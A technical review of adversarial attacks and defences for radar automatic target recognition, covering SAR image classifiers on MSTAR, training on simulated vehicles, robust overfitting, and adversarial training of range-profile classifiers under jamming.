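A filter designed for recognition has better reported results. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) rebuilds each chip with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and reconstructs it from them. The target's strongest scattering points guide the reconstruction, since their arrangement should change less under attack than the image's appearance. Training also separates out the information that doesn't help identify the class, so that the filter can discard it. On MSTAR, the method reaches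 over 90% accuracy under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones.

The reliability of these figures depends on whether the researchers computed the attacks through the reconstruction and averaged the gradients over any randomness in it, as a fair test of ME-Net required.

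## Small datasets and training on simulated images

The 2,425 chips in the standard MSTAR test show only ten vehicles. They are enough to measure precisely how well a network recognises those ten, but they are weak evidence of how well it would recognise any other T72 or BMP2. Adding more chips of the same vehicles wouldn't strengthen that evidence.

### Ten vehicles on familiar ground

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the test chips closely match the training chips. The two sets show the same vehicles from nearly all the same viewing angles, and each vehicle stands in the same place in the scene.

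The larger version of MSTAR has three T72s and three BMP2s, which differ in details such as side skirts. To measure the effect of changing the vehicle, Camus and colleagues also trained a network on only one vehicle of each type, tested it on all three, and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

| Class | Same vehicle in training and test | Different vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| T72 | 93.4% | 71.6% |
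| BMP2 | 80.5% | 67.7% |

These averages are rough because they cover only three vehicles of each type. A network trained on the T72 with serial number s7 recognised 84.3% of the chips of number 812, while one trained on number 132 recognised 64.8%. All six vehicles were measured in the same campaign, so a new landscape or season could lower accuracy further.

This also limits robust accuracy. If a network correctly classifies 72% of the image chips of an unfamiliar T72, its accuracy on those chips under attack can't exceed 72%, however well it scored on the standard test.

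The ground around the vehicles also helps the classifier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each chip into the target T, its shadow S and the surrounding clutter C. They then measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For the clutter it is

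$$\phi_C=\tfrac13[v(C)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16[v(CT)-v(T)]+\tfrac16[v(CS)-v(S)]+\tfrac13[v(CTS)-v(TS)]$$

Here v is the network's raw score for the true class when the listed regions keep their pixels and random noise replaces the rest. Each bracket is the change in score from adding the clutter to a different set of kept regions. The next table gives each region's share of the total contribution for four of the eight networks tested.

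| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the eight and relied most on the background. But these shares may overstate how much the clutter helps to tell the classes apart. If the clutter raised the raw scores of all ten classes equally, it would receive a large share without affecting the classification. Shaya's experiments are more direct evidence because they removed parts of the chips and measured accuracy.

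The grass around a tank can help identify it because the vehicles stood on slightly different ground, and the vegetation's height, density and water content affect its echo. Li and colleagues calculated the ratio of the target's mean brightness to the clutter's and found that it differs between classes in much the same way in the training and test sets. When they rescaled the clutter to make this ratio random, the clutter contributed less to the classification. The networks with the most parameters still relied heavily on the background, probably because rescaling leaves the texture unchanged.

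### Does the background make a network look robust?

In the paper on their warping attack, Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on the background can make a network seem more robust than it is, an effect they call "negative robustness". A network that relies mostly on the grass around a vehicle might give the same classification when the vehicle's echo changes. It would then pass a test that altered only the vehicle, but would misclassify the same vehicle in a different field.

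Their own evidence is a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the image areas that most raise a class's score. The map is brighter over the background than over the vehicle. They also cite Li and colleagues and an earlier study of image regions. A heat map shows where a network is sensitive, but supporting the claim requires comparing the robustness of networks that rely on the background to different degrees.

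Their attack provides some indirect support. With its looser limits on the background, it fooled eight undefended networks on an average of 78.6% of chips, compared with 73.0% for PGD. However, it also distorts the vehicle, and loosening either limit generally made it more successful, so the result doesn't show how much each region contributed.

They also assigned MSTAR chips to training and test sets at random, in a ratio of three to one. If the chips are about a degree apart, there is a 94% chance that at least one of a test chip's two neighbours is in the training set. This split therefore rewards memorising the background even more than the standard test does.

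Other results are evidence against a strong version of the claim. The simulated scatterers described earlier fooled undefended networks on most chips even when confined to the vehicle. Any information these networks take from the background did not protect them from changes to the vehicle. A better test would confine PGD first to the vehicle and then to an equal number of background pixels, with the same ε.

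Adversarial training might reduce background reliance, depending on how bright the ground is. Suppose the ground behind one class is 3 decibels brighter than behind another, a factor of 1.41 in amplitude, and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between them. If the darker ground has a mean amplitude of 0.06, an attacker can cross the threshold by changing every ground pixel by about 3/255, so training with a budget of 8/255 would make this cue useless. If the darker ground is grass with a mean amplitude of 0.20, crossing the threshold takes about 11/255, so the cue would remain useful after training. Repeating Shaya's tests on an adversarially trained network would test this.

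### Robust overfitting

A network can also overfit during adversarial training. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Clean accuracy usually doesn't reveal this, because it keeps improving on both sets, as *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) notes.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images was lower at the end of training than at its peak, by 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points on ImageNet. It also fell from its peak with one-step training and with TRADES.

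On CIFAR-10, the decline begins shortly after the training program reduces its learning rate, the size of each weight update. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* found no decline when training included 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) also found no robust overfitting when the attack was weak (small ε).

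Measurements of robust overfitting on SAR images are hard to find, but there is good reason to expect it because MSTAR has only 2,747 training chips, about a twentieth of CIFAR-10's 50,000. However, MSTAR's classes are easier to separate, and a perturbation of 8/255 may be a weaker or stronger attack on MSTAR than on CIFAR-10, depending on the pixel scale.

The existing results on small radar datasets don't show whether robust overfitting occurred, because the low scores on FUSAR-Ship and with 10% of MSTAR's labels come from networks tested only after training. Robust overfitting is a decline in accuracy on attacked held-out images as training continues, so detecting it requires a white-box attack on held-out chips after every few passes through the training set.

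The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Those images are difficult to choose on MSTAR. Most randomly chosen chips have a near-duplicate in the training set, so a network that memorises its training chips may still do well on the held-out ones. Holding out a whole range of aspect angles, or one of the three T72s, would be a stricter check. Choosing the stopping point on the test set would make the reported robust accuracy too high.

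### Training on simulated vehicles

An army usually can't collect radar images of an opponent's tank from every side, but it can simulate them from a three-dimensional computer model. The simulated images differ from measured ones even at the same viewing angle, because every simulator simplifies the physics. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls this difference the "synthetic/measurement gap".

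SAMPLE is the standard public dataset for studying the gap between simulated and measured images. It pairs 1,345 measured chips of ten vehicle types with simulations of the same vehicles from the same angles. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich et al. (2021) trained classifiers on only the simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. They tried several techniques, including adversarial training, which was meant to improve accuracy on clean images.

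The other techniques also help keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. Dropout switches off random units during training, label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Camus and colleagues reproduce the following results for these techniques on ResNet18.

| Training on simulated SAMPLE chips | Accuracy on measured chips |
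|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% |
| Label smoothing | 77.5% |
| Mixup | 80.1% |
| Gaussian noise and dropout | 88.3% |
| Gaussian noise, dropout and adversarial training | 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% |

Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the best combinations to almost 95%.

Random noise with dropout did more to bridge the gap between simulated and real images, adding 24 points compared with 13 for adversarial training alone. Adding adversarial training to the noise and dropout contributed only 1.2 more points. For resisting an attacker, however, training with random noise is nearly useless compared with training on worst-case changes.

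Adversarial training probably helps on measured images by changing which cues the network uses. In the linear classifier, it favoured strong cues over thousands of faint ones. If the simulator reproduces a vehicle's strong reflectors better than its faint details, a network that relies on the strong ones should also do better on real images. Robustness within the training budget can't explain the improvement, because the measured chips differ from the simulated ones by more than that budget. Speckle alone exceeds it in most grass pixels, and a turret that points the wrong way moves whole groups of bright points.

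### The MOCEM experiments

Camus and colleagues object that SAMPLE makes the task too easy. Its designers modelled the actual vehicles from the MSTAR campaign, using notes and photographs of their equipment. They also shifted each measured image to align the vehicle with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing the vehicle's class in advance. The images cover only 70° of viewing directions and leave out the front, rear and side views.

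A less favourable training set came from MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. It used one ready-made computer model from the internet for each MSTAR class, and many of the models' details were wrong. The ZIL131 truck was 40 cm too long, the gun turret of the ZSU23-4 pointed in a different direction, and the bulldozer's blade was off the ground. Each vehicle was simulated every half degree at three depression angles, giving about 21,600 images. The test set was the larger MSTAR version, with all three variants of the BMP2 and the T72.

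The methods that had worked on SAMPLE mostly failed. Noise, dropout and label smoothing together reached 20.3%, compared with 91.1% on SAMPLE. Adversarial training did best but reached only 27.2%. This was partly because the networks had learned to expect the vehicle at an exact position in the chip. Shifting the training images at random by up to five pixels raised ordinary training from 23.5% to 43.1% and adversarial training to 54.5%.

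Camus and colleagues then added domain randomisation, which varies the simulation's settings so widely that real images may fall within the range. For each image in each training pass, the program drew a new resolution, clutter level, clutter distribution, receiver noise level and vehicle position. It also deleted half of the brightest points at random, so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them.

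They changed the adversarial training as well. Instead of PGD with 50 steps, they used a single step with a limit on the total size of the change:

$$\tilde{x}=x+2\,\frac{\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\|_2}$$

The attack puts most of this change where the gradient is steepest. The change would alter each pixel by about 4/255 if it were spread evenly over a chip of 128 × 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

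The complete system reached 75.3% accuracy on measured MSTAR chips without training on any measured images. Accuracy ranged from 95.9% for the 2S1 howitzer to 47.6% for the BRDM2 scout car. The next table shows the results of removing the components one at a time, with each figure averaged over many training runs.

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 75.3% |
| Without averaging over shifted copies of each test chip | 74.2% |
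| Also without averaging ten networks | 73.4% |
| Also with ResNet18 instead of DenseNet121 | 66.7% |
| Also without adversarial training | 50.5% |
| Also without domain randomisation | 25.5 to 43.1% |

Removing adversarial training lowers the score by 16.2 points, the largest loss in the table that doesn't depend on a choice by the designer. Without domain randomisation, the designer has to choose a clutter level, and the loss is 7.4 points with the best level tested and 25.0 with the worst. A designer without measured images of the area wouldn't know which level was best.

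Camus and colleagues say that their accuracy is 48% higher than that of the best earlier method, which reaches 27.2% when trained without random shifts. The same method reaches 54.5% with random shifts, which reduces the advantage to 21 points. Nearly nine of those points come from the larger network and the averaging.

They also report that one step worked better than PGD, and that limiting the total change worked better than limiting each pixel, but it is unclear which data they used to make these comparisons. If they used the MSTAR test chips, the 75.3% is slightly optimistic for a vehicle that nobody has measured.

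Camus and colleagues also compare their system with the networks trained on one measured vehicle and tested on another. Their system recognises 77.2% of T72 chips and 80.2% of BMP2 chips, compared with 71.6% and 67.7% for those networks. This suggests that rough simulations can be about as useful as good measurements of a different vehicle. But the two systems use different networks, and a classifier can score well on two classes by choosing them too often. Camus and colleagues call for further experiments.

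### How much adversarial training contributes

The experiments on SAMPLE and MOCEM include several pairs of networks that differ only in adversarial training. All the networks in this table are ResNet18s trained on simulated images and tested on measured ones. In the SAMPLE rows marked "harder test", Camus and colleagues left the measured vehicles unaligned and added the other T72s and BMP2s.

| Simulated data | Other techniques | Without | With | Gain in points |
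|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | none | 63.8% | 76.8% | 12.9 |
| SAMPLE | noise, dropout | 88.3% | 89.5% | 1.2 |
| SAMPLE, harder test | shifts | 38.5% | 47.8% | 9.3 |
| SAMPLE, harder test | shifts, noise, dropout | 56.3% | 66.1% | 9.8 |
| MOCEM | none | 23.5% | 27.2% | 3.7 |
| MOCEM | shifts | 43.1% | 54.5% | 11.4 |
| MOCEM | shifts, noise, dropout | 30.0% | 36.9% | 6.9 |
| MOCEM | shifts, domain randomisation | 50.5% | 66.7% | 16.2 |

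Adversarial training helps in all eight comparisons, with two simulators and several combinations of other techniques, which is good evidence that it improves generalisation from simulated to measured images. The gain is hard to predict. It is small when a bigger problem, such as misplaced vehicles, limits accuracy, or when other techniques have already closed most of the gap. Random noise with dropout is less dependable, since it raised accuracy by 24 points on SAMPLE but lowered it by 13 on MOCEM with shifts.

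These figures do not measure resistance to attack, because every test chip was clean. The complete MOCEM system can keep at most 75% accuracy under attack, and it might keep far less. It uses one-step adversarial training, which sometimes fails abruptly as a defence. A designer who chooses the training attack by its effect on accuracy on clean measured chips could miss such a failure. A white-box attack on the networks with 50.5% and 66.7% accuracy would show whether the same training improves both generalisation and robustness.

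### Attacks computed on simulated images

The gap between simulated and measured images affects attackers too. An opponent probably can't obtain the defender's classifier or measured training images, but it can simulate images of its own vehicles. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests such an attacker on SAMPLE. The attacker trains a substitute network on simulated images, computes a perturbation for each one, and adds it to the matching measured image.

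The attacks targeted eleven ordinary networks trained on the measured chips, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. The table gives the average percentage of chips misclassified when the substitute network was a ResNet18. The translation-invariant attack averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image.

| Substitute network | PGD | Translation-invariant attack |
|---|---|---|
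| Trained on measured chips | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Trained on simulated chips | 25.0 | 42.5 |
| Trained on simulated chips, then adapted | 47.4 | 56.2 |

Using simulated images roughly halves the attacker's success, but random noise of the same size fooled the networks on only about 0.1% of chips.

The adaptation in the last row needs no measured images. It first retrains the substitute so that its gradient for a simulated chip points in nearly the same direction as its gradient for a noisy copy. It then searches for settings of the network's internal connections and activation functions that make the gradients still more stable. A gradient direction that changes little when noise is added is more likely to change little between a simulated chip and a measured one. In a test with 100 chips, the adaptation also raised the rate at which three simulated scatterers, computed on simulated chips, fooled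 four of the networks from 26% to 35%.

Camus and colleagues' objections to SAMPLE apply differently here. Assuming exact computer models is unrealistic for a defender who has to guess what an opponent's tank looks like, but quite realistic for an attacker who owns the tank. It is still generous to assume that the attacker knows the exact viewing angle and the vehicle's position in the chip, and can change individual pixels. The attack became less effective when the researchers trained the substitute and target networks on different random subsets of the data.

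The dataset is so small that the attacked chips had also been used to train the target networks. Networks usually classify images they were trained on with more confidence, so the attack might succeed more often on new chips.

The study also shows that how well a model generalises can be a poor guide to its adversarial behaviour. Peng and colleagues compared several versions of the attacker's ResNet18 by their accuracy on measured chips and by how often their PGD examples fooled the eleven target models.

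| Attacker's network, trained on simulated chips | Accuracy on measured chips | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 25.0% |
| With Gaussian noise | 90.9% | 17.6% |
| With dropout | 81.1% | 20.9% |
| After retraining for stable gradients | 77.4% | 36.2% |
| After the full adaptation | 46.8% | 45.2% |

The network that recognised measured vehicles best produced the least effective attacks, and the one that recognised them worst produced the most effective. These are the attacker's networks, so the table doesn't show how well a defended classifier would resist attacks. But it is clear evidence that accuracy on measured images can't replace an adversarial test.

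Adversarial training can even help the attacker. One of the competing methods in the study trains the substitute on adversarial examples with small perturbations. With PGD, this raised the average success rate from 25.0 to 30.5% for ResNet18, from 17.6 to 29.4% for the larger ResNet34, and from 39.0 to 44.6% for ConvNeXt. None of the target networks had adversarial training, so the study does not show how much the defence would reduce the threat.

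### Larger datasets and pretrained models

Most of this work still depends on images from the 1990s. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025) describes public measured data as limited and earlier research as focused on MSTAR and SAMPLE. In March 2026, Wickramasinghe and colleagues still used MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship for their robustness tests. Larger collections exist, such as the one used to pretrain SARATR-X, but few published studies seem to test the adversarial robustness of radar models pretrained this way.

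More images could help with robust overfitting, as they did on CIFAR-10. That experiment added 500,000 photographs with class labels to the adversarial training itself, whereas SARATR-X's pretraining used neither labels nor attacks. To repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment on radar, researchers would need many more images of the vehicle types the classifier has to recognise, preferably showing different individual vehicles on different ground.

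## Adversarial training of range-profile classifiers

A radar can record a range profile much faster than a SAR image, so collections of profiles can be far larger than MSTAR. One of the two ship datasets that Brient and colleagues use holds about 600,000 profiles of 93 ships. Researchers seem to have published only two methods that apply adversarial training to range profiles, and the abstracts of both papers omit most of the information needed to judge the methods.

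### How many cells a target fills

The size of a range cell follows from the radar's bandwidth B, as explained earlier. With B = 500 MHz,

$$\frac{c}{2B}=\frac{3\times 10^8}{2\times 5\times 10^8}=0.3\ \text{m}$$

so a vehicle 10 m long spans about 33 cells when the radar looks at it end-on. If the vehicle is 3.5 m wide, it spans about 12 cells from the side. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, simulate a radar with a bandwidth of 320 MHz, which gives cells of 0.47 m. An Airbus A320, about 38 m long, would fill about 80 of them from the front.

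The other cells contain only noise and clutter. In a profile of 128 cells, the length that Brient and colleagues use for MSTAR, about three quarters of the cells would lie outside the 10 m vehicle. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pads its profiles with zeros to 1,024 cells. An attack that may change every cell can therefore put most of its perturbation where there is no target.

### Aspect, shift and amplitude

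Lang and colleagues divide profile recognition into three stages: preprocessing, feature extraction and classification. Preprocessing has to remove noise and account for changes in the profile caused by aspect angle, the target's position in the window and the overall strength of the echo.

Aspect is the hardest of these to correct because the interference within a cell changes quickly as the target turns, while the target's outline in range changes more slowly.

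Profiles shift when the radar misestimates the target's distance, because it cuts each profile out of a longer recording around that estimate. With 0.3 m cells, an error of 0.3 m moves the profile by one cell. If a peak of 1.0 moves into a neighbouring cell that held 0.2, that cell changes by 0.8, about 25 times the usual budget of 8/255. A network could therefore resist every change within the budget and still fail when the profile moves by one cell.

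The echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a target twice as far away returns a quarter of the amplitude. Designers usually remove this difference by scaling each profile to a peak of 1 or to a total energy (the sum of the squared cell values) of 1.

The choice matters a great deal for an attack. The table uses an invented profile with a peak of 1, in which 33 target cells have a root-mean-square value of 0.34 and the rest are empty. It shows how much energy an attack with ε = 8/255 can add if it changes every cell by the full amount.

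| Scaling | Number of cells | Energy of the change, compared with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of 1 | 128 | 3% |
| Peak of 1 | 1,024 | 26% |
| Total energy of 1 | 128 | 13% |
| Total energy of 1 | 1,024 | 101% |

In the last row, the "small" change has as much energy as the target's echo. A robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore means little for range profiles unless the paper gives the scaling and the number of cells.

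The scaling is no obstacle to an attacker, who can compute the gradient through it. If u is the profile x after scaling to unit energy and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to u, then

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{\|x\|}\big[g-(g\cdot u)\,u\big]$$

The subtracted term is the part of the change that would only make the whole profile stronger or weaker, which the scaling would undo.

Alignment can introduce a new weakness if the system shifts each profile to put its centre of gravity in the middle of the window. Suppose the 33 target cells in the invented profile have a mean value of 0.3 and lie in the middle of 128 cells. Adding 8/255 to the 47 empty cells on one side moves the centre of gravity by about five cells, and the system then shifts the target by the same distance. Weighting the cells by energy instead of amplitude reduces the error to about half a cell. Researchers who attack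 profiles after alignment and feed them straight to the network would miss this weakness.

### Changes to every cell and changes to a few

*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews four studies from 2019 to 2022 that showed that profile classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Three allowed changes to every range cell, just as a pixel attack can change a whole image. The first, by Yuan, Wan and Chen, applied standard attacks for photographs to profiles and made a network mistake an An-26 transport aircraft for a Yak-42 airliner. Later studies also found single patterns that could each fool a classifier on many profiles.

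The fourth study changed only a few cells, which is closer to what an opponent could do to a real echo. Gao and colleagues note that it left out the effect of the target's orientation, while the other three did not address physical feasibility. All four show that networks are fragile when someone can edit their inputs, and the fourth is also some evidence of a practical threat.

A linear classifier shows why changing a few cells can be enough. If it has 128 weights of equal size a, changing every cell by 8/255 shifts the score by about 4a, and so does changing four cells by 1.0. On an MSTAR chip with 16,384 pixels, an attacker would have to change 514 pixels by 1.0 to match the effect of changing every pixel by 8/255. A single strong reflector can therefore account for a much larger share of the score in a profile than in an image.

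This affects the choice of training attack. On SAR images, Peng and colleagues found that training on small changes to every pixel gave almost no protection against attacks that add a few bright scatterers. The same could well be true of range profiles, but no published study of defences seems to have compared the two kinds of attack.

When the review came out in July 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no defence designed for range profiles. They suggested borrowing from speech recognition, where researchers disturb or compress a recording to break up an adversarial pattern before the network receives it. They were less hopeful about adversarial training and wrote that the resulting models cannot resist a second attack, which presumably means new examples computed on the trained model. This is too strong as a general claim, since the MSTAR networks in *ARMOR* kept 75 to 84% accuracy under such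 an attack. It is unknown whether range-profile classifiers can do as well.

### Contrastive adversarial training

The first defence appeared three weeks after the review, in *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Letters*. *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023) adds the N-pair loss to adversarial training. In its usual form, this loss compares a profile's representation f with one profile of the same class, f⁺, and one from each of the other classes:

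$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_i \exp\big(f\cdot f_i^- - f\cdot f^+\big)\Big)$$

Suppose there are three aircraft types, and a profile has a similarity of 2 to its partner and of 1 and 0 to the other two, which gives a loss of 0.41. If an attack raises the similarity to the nearer wrong type from 1 to 2, the loss rises to 0.76, and training pushes the two types apart again. According to the abstract, the method also balances the feature space to make the decision boundary smoother. When the boundary is at a similar distance from all the classes, fewer profiles lie close to it, where a small change could cause an error.

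The N-pair loss requires class labels, unlike contrastive pretraining without labels. The labels could help, because two profiles of the same aircraft from different angles may have little in common, and the label marks them as the same class. But the network still has to find features that both profiles share, and there may be few because so much of a profile depends on aspect.

The abstract claims a better defence than traditional adversarial training, but it names no dataset, network or attack method. It also gives no accuracy with or without an attack, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The abstract does not state whether the attacks used the gradients of each defended network. This could decide the comparison, because testing with adversarial examples from an undefended network made contrastive defences on MSTAR look much stronger than the evidence justified.

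### A defence in three parts

Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) protect a small convolutional network in three ways, according to the abstract of *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, published in the Chinese journal *Air & Space Defense*. The network goes through fast adversarial training, which normally means training on one-step attacks. An autoencoder cleans each profile before classification, and an anomaly detector checks the result afterwards.

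A denoising autoencoder D learns to recover a clean profile x from a copy with added noise n:

$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|D(x+n)-x\big\|^2$$

If D is trained on random noise, it learns to remove typical noise, and an attacker can look for a change that D passes on or even amplifies. The anomaly detector is meant to catch such changes, for example when the network's output differs from its usual output for ordinary profiles.

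Shen and colleagues tested the system on 6,000 measured samples of three types of air target. Attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases, clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, and classification took less than 20% longer. These costs are low enough for practical use. Here is what the two abstracts report:

| | Contrastive training | Three-part defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | not stated | 6,000 measured samples, three types |
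| Network | not stated | small convolutional network |
| Attacks | not stated | FGSM, PGD and a transferred attack |
| Clean accuracy | not stated | 2.1 points lower than before |
| Under attack | better than traditional adversarial training | attack succeeds in 9.2% of cases |
| Budget ε | not stated | not stated |
| Attack on the whole system | not stated | not stated |

Robust accuracy can be well below 90.8% even when the attack success rate is 9.2%, if profiles rejected by the anomaly detector count as failed attacks. Suppose an attack causes the network to misclassify 400 of 1,000 profiles, and the detector rejects 308 of these. Only 92 wrong answers are accepted, a success rate of 9.2%, but the network classified only 60% of the profiles correctly. For a radar operator, a rejected profile is better than a wrong identification, but the target still goes unidentified. An opponent who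 only wants to avoid recognition would count all 400 misclassifications as successes.

The detector also makes the clean figure harder to interpret, because if it rejects some ordinary profiles, the 2.1 points may or may not include those rejections. The abstract doesn't give the attack success rate without the defence, or specify whether 9.2% is the result for the strongest attack or an average. An average of 9.2% could include a PGD attack that succeeds more than 20% of the time, if the transferred and one-step attacks succeed in 2% and 5% of cases.

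The main doubt concerns the target of the attack. The abstract mentions FGSM, PGD and the transferred attack as tests of the small network, before it introduces the defence. An adaptive attack would have to get past all three parts at once, for instance by searching within the budget for the profile x′ that maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(D(x')),\,y\big)-\lambda\,A(x')$$

where A is the detector's anomaly score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding rejection. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute its gradient exactly. If Shen and colleagues instead reused examples computed on the undefended network, the 9.2% shows mainly that the system handles attacks meant for a different classifier. The known risk of abrupt failure in one-step training makes this more important.

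### Recognition under jamming

Radar engineers are more familiar with jammers, transmitters that interfere with the radar's reception, than with adversarial perturbations. Some jammers record the radar's pulse and send parts of it back, which adds false peaks to the profile. Research on recognition under jamming deals with much larger changes to the profile than adversarial training does, but these changes follow from known signal processing.

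Sun and colleagues study profiles after the radar has cut out the parts of the signal that the jammer covered. The gaps leave ghost copies of the target at regular distances:

$$y'(t)=\sum_n A'\,\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{n\tau_f}{T_f}\right)y\!\left(t-\frac{n}{T_f}\right)$$

Here y is the profile without jamming, A′ is a constant amplitude, $T_f$ is the spacing of the gaps in frequency, $\tau_f$ is the width of each piece that remains, and sinc u is sin(πu)/(πu). If half of the signal remains, the first ghost on each side is 64% as strong as the true profile. On a profile with a peak of 1, that is 20 times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

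The radar makes the gaps itself, so it can compute how they would distort a single ideal point. Sun and colleagues give their network this distorted point along with the profile, so it can learn which peaks are probably ghosts. They also train it with a contrastive loss that uses class labels. They tested the method on six simulated aircraft types and on 5,661 measured profiles of five airliner types, under 21 settings (20 with jamming and one without). The network trained on 15 of these settings. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "basic network" means the same design without the distorted point and the contrastive loss.

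| Data | Network | Settings used in training | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | basic | 96.4 | 76.4 |
| Simulated | full method | 97.2 | 84.3 |
| Measured | basic | 96.4 | 81.9 |
| Measured | full method | 97.3 | 89.0 |

The two networks perform nearly equally on familiar settings, but the full method is 7 to 8 points better on new ones. Tests on familiar settings alone would have shown almost no benefit from including the physical information. Testing an adversarially trained classifier against the same attack used in training has a similar problem.

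The new settings may still be easier than they look. Sun and colleagues split the profiles by viewing angle for the familiar settings but seem to have used all angles for the new ones. If so, many test profiles contain the same echo as a training profile, with different jamming.

Zhao and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2023 review, add one to four kinds of jamming to each profile, chosen at random from 15 possible combinations. On the measured data, the jamming has about 3 to 32 times the energy of the target's echo. The adversarial change in the invented 128-cell profile had 3% of the target's energy, so the jamming has roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much energy relative to the target.

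Their network splits its internal representation into one part for the target and one for the jamming. It can learn to reconstruct both during training because the researchers mixed the signals themselves and know each component. They report that it recognizes both the target and the jamming better than earlier networks did.

The training program creates new mixtures in every pass through the data, much as adversarial training creates new perturbations. But it draws the jamming j at random and so minimises an average:

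$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{j}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+j),y\big)$$

Adversarial training would replace the inner average with a maximum over the permitted jamming. This makes a very large difference for a perturbation with 128 independent cells, but should make a smaller one for jamming that depends on only a few parameters. A researcher could test each of the 20 jamming settings of Sun and colleagues and report the lowest accuracy, which would be a better indication of performance against a capable opponent than the average over six new settings.

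Neither study tests small, computed perturbations. Networks that are robust to speckle are still vulnerable to these perturbations, and the same could be true of networks that are robust to strong jamming.

### What the aspect angle adds

Brient and colleagues improved recognition by giving the network the aspect angle, as described earlier. In the version they used for sequences of profiles, the angle φ sets a factor and an offset for each channel of features:

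$$h'_c=\gamma_c(\varphi)\,h_c+\beta_c(\varphi)$$

where $h_c$ is the normalised output of channel c. The network can thus give more weight to features that are useful from a particular direction.

A working radar has to estimate the angle from the target's motion. Brient and colleagues did this with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy position measurements into a smooth track. They report a median error of 5° in their abstract but less than 3° in the detailed results. The worst tenth of track segments had errors of around 11 to 12°. On the ship dataset that covered angles more evenly, a network that classified whole sequences of profiles reached 80.0% accuracy without the angle, 90.6% with the true angle and 90.2% with the estimate. For single profiles, accuracy rose less, from about 74% to 79% with the true angle and to 76 or 77% with the estimate.

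An angle estimate that is several degrees off still helps, even though the fine structure of the profile changes within a fraction of a degree, probably because the network can use the estimate to judge the target's length. A ship 100 m long extends about 71 m along the line of sight at 45° and 64 m at 50°, so with an error of 5° the network can still tell a short ship seen end-on from a long one seen at an angle.

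Giving the network the angle could make it more or less robust. The angle narrows the set of plausible profiles, which may leave a wider margin around each class. But the factor γ also multiplies any perturbation an attacker has added to the features, so a large γ could amplify an attack. Brient and colleagues did not test the network against attacks.

The angle input can also be wrong, because a ship in a current or an aircraft in a crosswind does not point exactly where it is going. A white-box test of such a classifier should therefore let the attacker choose both the change to the profile and an angle error within the range that tracking normally produces.

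### Public data and reproducibility

MSTAR is the best starting point for a repeatable experiment. Brient and colleagues have published some of their data and code that turns the public MSTAR chips into range profiles of ten vehicle types. The code rebuilds the complex image from its magnitude and phase, reverses the image formation in the cross-range direction, and sums the amplitudes in each of 128 range cells. One of the four vulnerability studies also used profiles derived from MSTAR.

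These profiles differ slightly from what a radar would record with a single pulse. If the program adds amplitudes over the whole 3° arc observed, it averages out much of the rapid variation with angle. Echoes from two reflectors side by side, 3 m apart, would go through about ten cycles of reinforcement and cancellation over that arc. The derived profiles may therefore be easier to classify than real ones, and a classifier's robust accuracy on them may also be too high.

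Measured aircraft profiles are harder to obtain. The other three vulnerability studies used the same three aircraft types, the Yak-42, the An-26 and the Cessna Citation S/II. Zhao and colleagues also used three measured types, which may be from the same collection. They call the collection widely used, but it doesn't appear to have an official public release. Three classes also make a fairly easy test, since random guessing would be right a third of the time.

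As a result, researchers can repeat the experiment on aspect angle with MSTAR, but they can't check either defence from its abstract. They could also test adversarial training on the MSTAR profiles, which would take little computation because a profile has only 128 inputs, compared with 16,384 for a chip. As with the chips, they would need to hold out whole ranges of aspect angle for the test.

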